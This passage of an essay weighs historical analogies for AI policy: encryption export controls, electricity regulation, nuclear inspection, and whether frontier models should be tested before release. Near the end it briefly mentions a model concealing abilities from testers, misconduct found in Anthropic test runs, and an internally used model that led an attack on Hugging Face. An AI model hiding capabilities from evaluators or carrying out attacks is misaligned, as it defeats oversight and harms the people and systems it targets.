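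A voluntary promise could also gain some legal force, as websites' privacy policies did. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and from the late 1990s the FTC used that rule against websites that broke their own policies. It might do the same to an AI company that advertised an audit but never had one done. The FTC is already investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. But companies can reduce their risk by promising less, so such enforcement can discourage the most useful promises.

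### Encryption as a weapon and as speech

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, American export law listed most encryption software as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. A company could get permission to sell ordinary software abroad if the software's encryption keys were short, usually no more than 40 bits (ones and zeros) long.

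A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A computer that tried a million a second would try them all in less than 13 days. With a 56-bit key, the same computer would need 65,536 times as long, or nearly 2,300 years. Netscape therefore produced two versions of its market-leading web browser, one with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message protected by the weak version in eight days, using about 120 workstations.

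Listing encryption as a munition made sense while armies and spies were its main users, but the comparison became strained once banks and shops needed it too. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer called Philip Karn export a book containing encryption programs, but not a floppy disk of the same programs. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish a program he had written. In 1996 a federal judge found no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French, and ruled that code was speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999, then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case.

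By then the export controls on encryption were failing for practical reasons. Foreign companies sold strong encryption that American companies could not export, and American software exporters complained about lost sales. In 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt an American encryption program by scanning printed copies of its code, which had been legally exported as books. The Clinton administration also wanted people to shop online, which required secure payments. It moved commercial encryption from the weapons list to the Commerce Department's control in late 1996 and loosened limits on 56-bit exports in 1998. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a review.

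The munitions comparison shaped the original policy by giving the decision to officials who licensed weapons. But the government already wanted to read foreign messages, and the weapons list was a convenient means to that end. The speech comparison helped Bernstein and put pressure on the government, but I suspect commerce did more, since the administration had begun to loosen the rules before the appeals court ruled.

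The controls also continued to cause harm after they ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick a browser into using them, which left Americans as exposed as anyone else.

The lesson for AI depends on whether a company has released its model. GLM 5.2 has 744 billion parameters and would take up about 744 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Someone with a connection of one gigabit a second could download it in about 100 minutes. A government could not recall that model, just as it could not recall the scanned encryption program. But encryption ran on any personal computer, while a model of that size needs a server with several specialised chips, which helps the government.

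A company that keeps its model's parameters private and sells access over the internet is easier for a government to control, as the Commerce Department's June restriction on two Anthropic models showed. But Anthropic had to cut off everyone's access to the models, while Netscape could ship a browser with weaker encryption abroad.

Strong encryption mainly protects people, so past controls on it mostly weakened defenders. A model that finds software flaws also helps attackers, so delaying its public release could help defenders. The history of encryption controls is therefore good evidence against trying to contain published software, but weaker evidence against guarding a model before its release.

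### Electricity after the accidents

Electric companies in New York strung their first wires overhead, often tangled and unsupervised. *The 'Old AI'* (Clarke and Cooke, 2022) describes how a live wire killed a lineman above a lunchtime crowd in Manhattan, with several city aldermen among the witnesses. The companies had resisted burying the wires, including through court injunctions, but public alarm overcame their resistance. Most of the city's electricity was off around the end of 1889 while the wires were moved underground, and many New Yorkers used candles and gas lamps on New Year's Eve.

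Clarke and Cooke are not historians. They spent about two weeks on the subject, and one of them thought it more likely than not that their account contained an important error. It does contain errors. For example, they say that Britain extended public ownership to electricity distribution around 1928, but this happened in 1948. They also make the New York rules sound like a simple response to accidents. The state had ordered the wires underground in 1884, and the companies had stalled. The lineman's death in October 1889 mostly led the city to enforce the existing law.

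Commercial rivals used the deaths for their own purposes. Edison's company sold direct current, while its competitors sold alternating current at higher voltages. Edison told the public that he would like to ban alternating current. He also opposed burying the wires, which was the better remedy, claiming it would only move the deaths into homes and shops. Gas companies spread fear of electricity too, although gas lighting caused more fires and deaths. Neither Edison nor the gas companies got what they wanted in the long run. Baker Botts reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has raised a similar concern about AI, warning against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that protect them from competition.

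Much of the useful early electrical regulation came from experts and insurers. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters published standards for wiring in 1881, and insurers charged less for buildings that met them. Underwriters Laboratories tested switches, sockets and wires, and published a list of approved devices in 1898. Engineers and other specialists wrote the National Electrical Code of 1897, which many later public rules drew on. Insurers could do this because they paid for the fires and could count them. They would find it harder to price AI risks, most of which are too new to have a record of claims.

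When Britain's Parliament first regulated electric lighting, it borrowed a rule from tramways that suited the new technology badly. The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 allowed a town to buy out the local electric company after 21 years, much as an act of 1870 had let towns buy out tramways. Tramways were a mature business by then, but electric lighting was a gamble, and investors complained that they would take the risk and then lose the profits. Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888. Historians disagree about how much damage the original rule did, since cheap gas and a speculative boom in electrical shares just before the act may also have held the industry back.

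American states also copied an earlier case when they turned electric companies into public utilities. A utility gets a local monopoly, and in exchange a public commission controls its prices and requires it to serve everyone. In 1877 the Supreme Court had allowed Illinois to limit what grain warehouses charged. The Court relied on an old English doctrine about ferries, wharves and mills, which held that a business the public depends on must accept some public control. States already had railway commissions. In 1907 Wisconsin gave its commission power over electricity, and New York created one with similar powers. Most other states followed within about a decade.

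The comparison was sound because electric companies, like railways, had networks that were expensive to duplicate. If running wires past every house in a town of 10,000 customers costs $1 million a year, one company can cover that cost by charging each customer $100. Two companies that both wire the whole town and split the customers equally must charge $200. AI companies also have large fixed costs, but a customer can reach any of them through the same internet connection and switch between them in minutes. The case for a regulated monopoly is therefore much weaker for AI models, at least while several companies remain close competitors.

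The railway comparison changed how the states governed electricity by giving them a ready-made institution, the regulatory commission. It also helped people who already wanted regulation. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electric company, began calling for state regulation in 1898 because he wanted protection from competitors and from towns that might set up their own power stations. A commission gave him both, and it made his company a safer investment. When Altman and other executives ask for regulation, this history is a reason to look closely at which rules they want. It is not a reason to assume that the rules must be bad, since householders got a safer and cheaper supply from the system Insull promoted.

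### Nuclear weapons and the search for an AI inspectorate

Martin and Halina argue in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that AI resembles the electrical grid more than the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The grid grew piece by piece, mostly in private hands, and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The Manhattan Project applied settled science to one clearly defined goal. It gathered the leading experts in one effort, spent an unprecedented sum, and worked under the fear of a Nazi bomb.

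One of these differences has since disappeared, which shows that the similarities between two technologies can change while people are still debating the comparison. In 2019, Martin and Halina estimated the project's cost at about $30 billion in current money and thought the world might take decades to invest as much in AI. Five technology companies invested more than ten times that sum in 2025 alone, much of it in data centres for AI.

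Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, sorts them into four problem areas:

- Early development: scientists knew by about 1939 that a bomb might be possible, and some tried to keep the research secret. Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that secrecy would not keep a leading AI company far enough ahead to leave much time for safety work.
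- International security: Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors adapt the idea that nuclear powers deter each other because neither could survive a war. In their version, each great power would hold back from seizing a decisive lead in AI because its rivals could sabotage its data centres.
- International institutions and agreements: many authors consider an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons.
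- Domestic safety: some propose that an AI developer should have to show a regulator that certain risks are below a set limit, as the operator of a nuclear plant does.

Hatz finds the works on domestic safety fairly optimistic. Opponents of regulation can point out that American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors after the 1970s, although high costs and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed.

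The proposal for an "IAEA for AI", modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, has had the most public attention. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the agency was a precedent for controlling a technology. Its inspectors can count the material an atomic bomb needs, plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is rare and hard to make. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon. Critics reply that AI runs on software that anyone can copy, that private companies dominate its development, and that governments disagree about its dangers. They also say that an inspector who found a large AI system would still not know whether it was dangerous, because AI has thousands of uses and nuclear weapons have only one.

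Elisabeth Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, thinks this last contrast is too simple. She observes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have centered on disagreements about where peaceful use ends. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. Governments negotiated the line between peaceful and military use over many years, and they might be able to negotiate one for AI. But an inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and nobody has a comparably reliable measure of how dangerous a model is.

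Advocates of controls on computing hardware, such as Sastry and colleagues, say chips are partly like plutonium because officials can count them and few firms make them. Mauricio Baker, whose study of arms control Hatz reviews, argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear treaties if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the methods early. But unlike plutonium, chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them, and once a company has trained a model, others can copy it.

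Chips also differ from plutonium because the number needed to train a given model keeps falling, while physics roughly fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs. If the number keeps falling as fast as it did between 2019 and 2026, on the simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a model that takes 70,000 chips to train will take only 100 of the same chips seven years later. Controlling chips can delay the spread of the newest capabilities, but the delay will end unless inspectors track ever smaller numbers of chips.

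Hatz replies to all these objections that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. Nuclear strategy provides concepts for describing rivalry between great powers, even when the rivalry takes another form. Failed plans can also be instructive. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would take over all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it because, according to one study in the review, it believed the plan would preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that preserved one country's lead would probably fail for the same reason. Hatz adds that radical plans such as Baruch's make it easier to discuss radical plans for AI.

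This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it gives less support to any particular proposal. Anyone who wants to build an AI inspectorate still has to show that inspectors could find what they were looking for. A precedent can also widen the debate without improving it, since people may take a plan more seriously simply because Niels Bohr once supported something similar.

So far the nuclear comparison has influenced what scholars propose much more than what governments do. More than three years after Altman's testimony, governments have not created an IAEA for AI. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips in a way that resembles nuclear controls, but its stated concern about China's military would have led to much the same rule without the nuclear comparison. It began the main restrictions in October 2022, before most of the works in Hatz's review had appeared.

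According to Röhrlich, President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology and limit the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear development look legitimate despite its risks and to draw attention away from the military programme. The agency did not open until 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. Röhrlich says the controls that followed were the ones governments would accept rather than the most foolproof ones available.

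## How can a good analogy be told from a bad one?

Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to say what makes one analogy better than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found an acceptable general rule, or even a plausible candidate. But philosophers, historians and psychologists have developed tests that can expose a weak analogy before a government acts on it.

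### Which likenesses count

Counting likenesses is not a reliable way to judge an analogy, because two things with many features in common may not share others. The encyclopedia gives an example about swans. Among swans, "is the same colour as" follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as" does among lines. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but we wouldn't expect lines of equal length to do so, because the shared rules have nothing to do with flocking.

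The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), sorted the features of a source case into three groups, partly using terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes:

- Positive analogy: features that the two things are known to share.
- Negative analogy: features in which they are known to differ.
- Neutral analogy: features of the source case that the new thing may or may not have.

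One of her examples compared a gas to a crowd of billiard balls. Molecules move and collide as the balls do, but they have no colour. Physicists did not know at first which other properties the two shared, and they made the comparison to find out.

Hesse accepted an inference by analogy only if it met three conditions. The two things must share some observable features. In the source case, those features must be causally connected to the inferred one. And there must be no known essential difference between the two cases in those causes. Electricity's slow start illustrates the last two conditions. The gains from electric motors were delayed partly because factories had to reorganise work. A hospital that adopts AI has to do the same, so the comparison supports expecting a delay there. Electricity also had to wait for power networks to be built, but AI has no close equivalent, so an official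 who copied electricity's forty-year lag would be counting a cause of delay that mostly doesn't apply.

These conditions can be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Metal points attracted the fluid, and he guessed correctly that they would attract lightning too, though he knew of no cause linking this to the other features. But people could test his guess with a metal rod, and he ended with the words "Let the experiment be made." A government can seldom test an AI policy so easily, so it has more need of a causal reason.

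Courts also have to decide which similarities are relevant. In 1932 the House of Lords held that a manufacturer owed a duty of care to a customer who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The manufacturer could foresee such harm, and the customer had no chance to inspect the drink. A court later applied the decision to engineers whose careless repair had caused a lift to collapse, even though lifts and ginger beer are very different products. Another court refused to apply it to a defective crane, because the injured workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about its faults.

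The philosopher John Norton concludes that each good analogy depends on particular facts about the things compared, which someone has to investigate case by case. If he is right, an official can't use the history of electricity as a substitute for learning about AI.

### The comparison that comes to mind first

In *Analogy*, the psychologist Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as two sets of things that share the same system of relations, even if the things themselves look nothing alike. But people don't always search their memories for shared relations. In experiments that Gentner and two colleagues published in 1993, a new story tended to remind people of old stories with similar characters, although the same people thought that stories with a similar plot were a sounder basis for inference.

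Thomas Gilovich showed in 1981 that irrelevant similarities to a past event can influence people's judgments about foreign policy. He gave students an imaginary crisis in which a large country threatened a small one. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, they fled in small boats and the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. These details had no bearing on what the United States should do, but students whose version recalled the Second World War favoured stronger intervention.

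Yuen Foong Khong found a similar habit among the officials who took the United States into Vietnam. For *Analogies at War* (1992), he studied records of their private discussions and interviewed some of them. The officials compared Vietnam most often to Korea, where a communist north had invaded a non-communist south in 1950 and American forces had driven it back. In October 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, pointed out important differences between the two conflicts. The Korean War had begun with an open invasion, South Korea's government was stable, and the United States had fought there under a United Nations mandate. Ball thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide, but his colleagues kept to Korea.

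Khong argues that the comparison with Korea also influenced how American officials fought in Vietnam. China had entered the Korean War when American troops advanced too far north, so officials chose gradual bombing over a heavier attack that might bring China in again. They may have already decided to fight and picked Korea as a justification. Khong's best evidence against this is that they used the comparison in private, where they had less need to persuade anyone, though people can also rationalise in private.

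Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught government officials at Harvard, proposed a simple precaution in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before drawing a lesson from the past, officials should write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. They should then list how it resembles the earlier case and how it differs.

One of their examples was the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier died at Fort Dix, New Jersey, of a virus that resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated before the government stopped, after reports that the vaccine occasionally caused paralysis, and no pandemic came. A list of differences between 1918 and 1976 would have included that nobody had found the virus spreading beyond the base.

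Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new facts would change the decision. They called this "Alexander's question" after Russell Alexander, a public health expert who asked it while officials were planning the vaccination. He preferred to make the vaccine and store it until there was more sign of an epidemic.

### Experiments on forecasts and metaphors

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007), Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong found that a similar discipline improved forecasts. They gave experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a takeover bid and a dispute over water, and asked what the parties would decide. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Others had to list similar cases, rate how similar each one was, and match its outcome to one of the possible decisions. The forecasts the researchers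 derived from these answers were right 46 per cent of the time. Accuracy reached 60 per cent among experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one.

Those experts may simply have known more, and even they were wrong two times in five. The method also suits events that happen often, such as strikes, which a negotiator may have seen a dozen times. Nobody has lived through that many technologies that speed up their own development.

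The evidence that a single metaphor changes people's opinions is mixed. In Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky's crime experiment, which Maas cites, nearly three quarters of the people who read about crime as a "beast" suggested tougher enforcement, compared with a little over half of those who read about it as a "virus". When the researchers asked what had influenced them, hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor.

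In 2014, Gerard Steen and two colleagues published four follow-up experiments. They added a version of the report with no metaphor and, in two of the experiments, asked for people's opinions beforehand. Reading about crime made people keener on enforcement, but the choice of metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with two new experiments, in which they again found an effect, and with evidence that public opinion on crime had shifted in the meantime. Any effect evidently depends on the wording and the period.

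At least one experiment has tested metaphors for AI. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people use a conversational agent that human workers operated behind the scenes. They gave users different metaphors for the agent, such as a toddler or a trained professional. It behaved the same way for everyone, but users rated it more highly when the metaphor had led them to expect little. The experiment concerned satisfaction with a product, so it is only loose evidence about how a phrase like "the new electricity" affects support for regulation.

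### The argument from the record

The most popular argument from history is that people feared earlier technologies, those technologies turned out well, and AI probably will too. This argument does not depend on comparing AI to any particular technology. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, presents history as a reminder that technology makes lives better. In Townhall's *Free AI* (2026), the writer Adam Thierer says that technology has been "a friend of humanity" and that AI will be too if we allow it. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, recalls fears in 1940s newspapers that computers would reduce people to "degenerate serfs". Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* lists nine past panics, including Socrates' fear that writing would ruin memory and the Victorian belief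 that cycling could disfigure the face.

Some writers base policy advice on this. The investment firm a16z calls the fear of AI a moral panic like those over electric lighting and radio. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) asked policymakers to pause any new laws aimed directly at generative AI until the "hysteria" had passed.

However, a list of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false, because it leaves out the correct ones. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, and American doctors warned about leaded petrol in 1925. Both were right, but governments took most of a century to act on the warnings fully. Other products did harm without causing much alarm at first. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno Optimism* (2019) gives the example of Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer and was later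 banned by international agreement. Public fear is a poor guide to danger, so waiting for the public to calm down makes no more sense than acting because it is frightened.

The claim that earlier technologies turned out well is better evidence, and we can put a rough number on it. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 technologies that transformed economies, from the domestication of plants to the internet and nanotechnology. Suppose that none of them caused a global catastrophe. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases, which he applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it will happen in the next one is

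(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With no catastrophes in 24 trials, that is 1/26, or about 4 per cent. The rule assumes that, before looking at the record, we consider every possible rate of catastrophe p between 0 and 1 equally likely. It then averages those rates, giving each one a weight equal to the chance that it would produce a clean record:

∫p(1 − p)²⁴dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)²⁴dp = (1/650) ÷ (1/25) = 1/26

The answer depends heavily on what we count as a trial.

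| Cases counted, assuming no catastrophe in any | Number | Chance for the next |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, electricity and computers | 3 | 20% |
| The past panics listed by Dossier | 9 | 9% |
| Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's technologies | 24 | 4% |
| American patents | over 12 million | about 1 in 12 million |

The rule also assumes that the cases are alike in the way that matters, like balls drawn from a single bag. The wheel and the waterwheel are poor evidence about a technology that can act without instructions. Lipsey and his colleagues chose their technologies for economic importance, so nuclear weapons aren't on the list. It is also unclear whether AI should count as a 25th case. If the continuity claim is right, AI is a late stage of the computer, which is already on the list, and we can't predict the computer's eventual effects from the record of the other technologies.

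The list may already include a technology that led to a global catastrophe, the three-masted sailing ship. It took Europeans and their diseases to the Americas, where, by one estimate, disease and conquest killed about 55 million people by 1600, around a tenth of the world's population. If we count that as a global catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 2/26, or nearly 8 per cent.

Another problem is that only survivors can inspect the historical record. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each develop 24 technologies, and each technology has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone in its civilisation. About 80 civilisations would survive. Their historians would find no extinctions in their own records and calculate a risk of 4 per cent per technology. If the true risk were 1 per cent, about 786 would survive, and their historians would also calculate 4 per cent. Philosophers disagree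 about how to correct for this, since our survival is also some evidence that the risks were low. The problem is much smaller for disasters that would have left witnesses, and survivors can still study near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis.

Even if we accept the 4 per cent figure, it doesn't support inaction. A 1/26 chance of losing $1,000 billion is an expected loss of $38 billion. The imaginary $10 billion licensing scheme would be worth having if it removed a little over a quarter of that risk.

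*The technology bucket error*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes one contributor's defense of "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb, like "lying is bad", which people can set aside when they have enough evidence. This seems right. The record of past technologies gives us a starting estimate, which we should then raise or lower based on evidence about AI itself.

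### Using several source cases

Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, draws on four technologies rather than one. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares them on features that affected how people governed each.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
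| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that officials can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

He then considers which historical case would suit AI under different conditions. If AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that officials can monitor, something like the nuclear system may suit it. If the risks are minimal, governments can leave most decisions to industry and technical bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, he prefers the example of genetic engineering and warns against repeating the encryption controls.

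In the early 1970s, scientists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms worried that they might create microbes that caused cancer. They called for a voluntary pause, which laboratories around the world observed. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed to resume the work with restrictions. Vermeer attributes this success to a small community of researchers and a narrow set of technical questions. Similar norms failed in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers knew of his work and did not stop him. Vermeer thinks a pause in AI research would fail without agreement on the risks, and notes that even many of those who signed the 2023 call for a pause ignored it.

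Vermeer's framework focuses on facts about AI, but those facts can change. A new capability may first appear in an expensive model that only a few companies can train, which makes it resemble nuclear technology. As training gets cheaper and others release open-weight models, the capability becomes more like genetic engineering. Officials can also misjudge the risks at the start. Vermeer's table lists no security risks for the internet because people saw few in its early years, so an official using his method in 1985 would have chosen light governance three years before the Morris worm.

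Vermeer doubts that AI will ever inspire the kind of fear that Hiroshima and later nuclear tests did, which could make agreement harder. Röhrlich warns against making too much of this difference, because it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Vermeer ends with a caution from Maas that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half".

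Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its worst risks, the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and earlier computing in the way it spreads. The nuclear comparison calls for independent audits, incident reporting and some export controls, the industrial one for retraining and wage insurance, and the computing one for attention to privacy and concentrated ownership. He considers the three comparisons complementary, but they can conflict. For example, open-source development, which he values as a counterweight to dominant firms, also makes dangerous capabilities harder to control.

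More usefully, he proposes five tests of whether AI still fits the historical pattern:

- Simple trends continue to predict how well models perform.
- Systems do not materially improve their own training without human oversight.
- Audits and incident reports reduce harm reliably.
- Computing power, energy and data still limit progress.
- Labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years.

By late 2026 the results were mixed. Chips and power still limited AI companies, and total employment had held up. AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, though people were directing the work. The second test would not detect this speedup, because research could go many times faster and still pass as long as somebody oversaw it. The summer's break-ins were a poor result on the third test.

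Both frameworks start from the past, but RAND (2025) describes a workshop that combined history with "backcasting", in which people imagine a future they want and work out how to reach it. Backcasting makes participants say what they want a comparison to help them achieve.

### Whether to test frontier models before release

American companies voluntarily let outsiders test their frontier models. Governments could require independent testing before release, and the three historical cases most often compared to AI support different conclusions about whether they should.

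| Source case | Usual practice | Main reason | Implication for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Companies release most software without permission and repair it later | Most faults are cheap to fix | Voluntary tests, with approval required only for uses such as medical devices |
| Electricity | Independent laboratories test appliances against published standards | Buyers can't judge the hazard, but engineers can measure it | Outside tests, required once good standards exist |
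| Nuclear technology | A regulator licenses a plant before it operates | One accident can do enormous, lasting damage | Approval by a public body, with inspectors inside the company |

Each case resembles AI in a relevant way. Frontier models are software, and developers can often correct them after release. Customers can't inspect the models, just as the ginger beer drinker couldn't see the snail. And some people think a model could cause a catastrophe.

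The choice between them depends mainly on a factual question: how much harm could a newly released model do before anyone corrected it? A required test is worth its cost if

p × d × L > C

where p is the chance that the model has a dangerous fault or ability, d is the chance that the test finds it and prevents the harm, and L and C are again the loss and the cost, including any delay. Suppose the test costs $100 million, p is 1 per cent and d is one half. Then L must be more than $20 billion.

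In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. One estimate put the direct loss to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. If a frontier model could do about that much damage at worst, the required test costs too much. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima nuclear accident at about $190 billion. If the worst case is more like that, the test is well worth its cost. Testing can also make sense for small hazards if it is cheap. A $10,000 test of a new kettle, with a 5 per cent chance of a dangerous fault and a 90 per cent chance of finding it, pays for itself if the fault would cause losses of about $222,000, roughly the damage from one serious house fire.

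The likely size of L depends partly on how a company releases its model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the case for testing it before release is stronger than for an equally capable model that a company keeps on its own servers. The people who disagree about testing also disagree about L. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have many chances to intervene before a capability does great harm, while the AI Futures Project expects far fewer.

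The value of d depends on what the testers are looking for. A useful ability, such as finding flaws in software, should show up repeatedly in a good test unless the model conceals it. Rare misconduct of the kind Anthropic found in its test runs is much harder to catch, and the comparison with electricity is weakest here.

Testing before release would also miss models that a company uses only internally, such as the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei's plan to place evaluators inside AI companies has precedents, although Townhall columnist John Stossel doubts that anything like it has ever worked. American government inspectors have worked inside slaughterhouses for more than a century, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s.

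Alexander's question is useful to both sides. Supporters of voluntary testing should say what discovery in an unreleased model would justify making tests mandatory, and supporters of mandatory testing should say how many years of harmless results would justify ending the requirement. Both need test results to answer, and under a voluntary system the companies with the worst results have the least reason to share them. That is an argument for requiring companies to run the tests and report the results to a regulator, even before lawmakers agree on whether a bad result should block a release.
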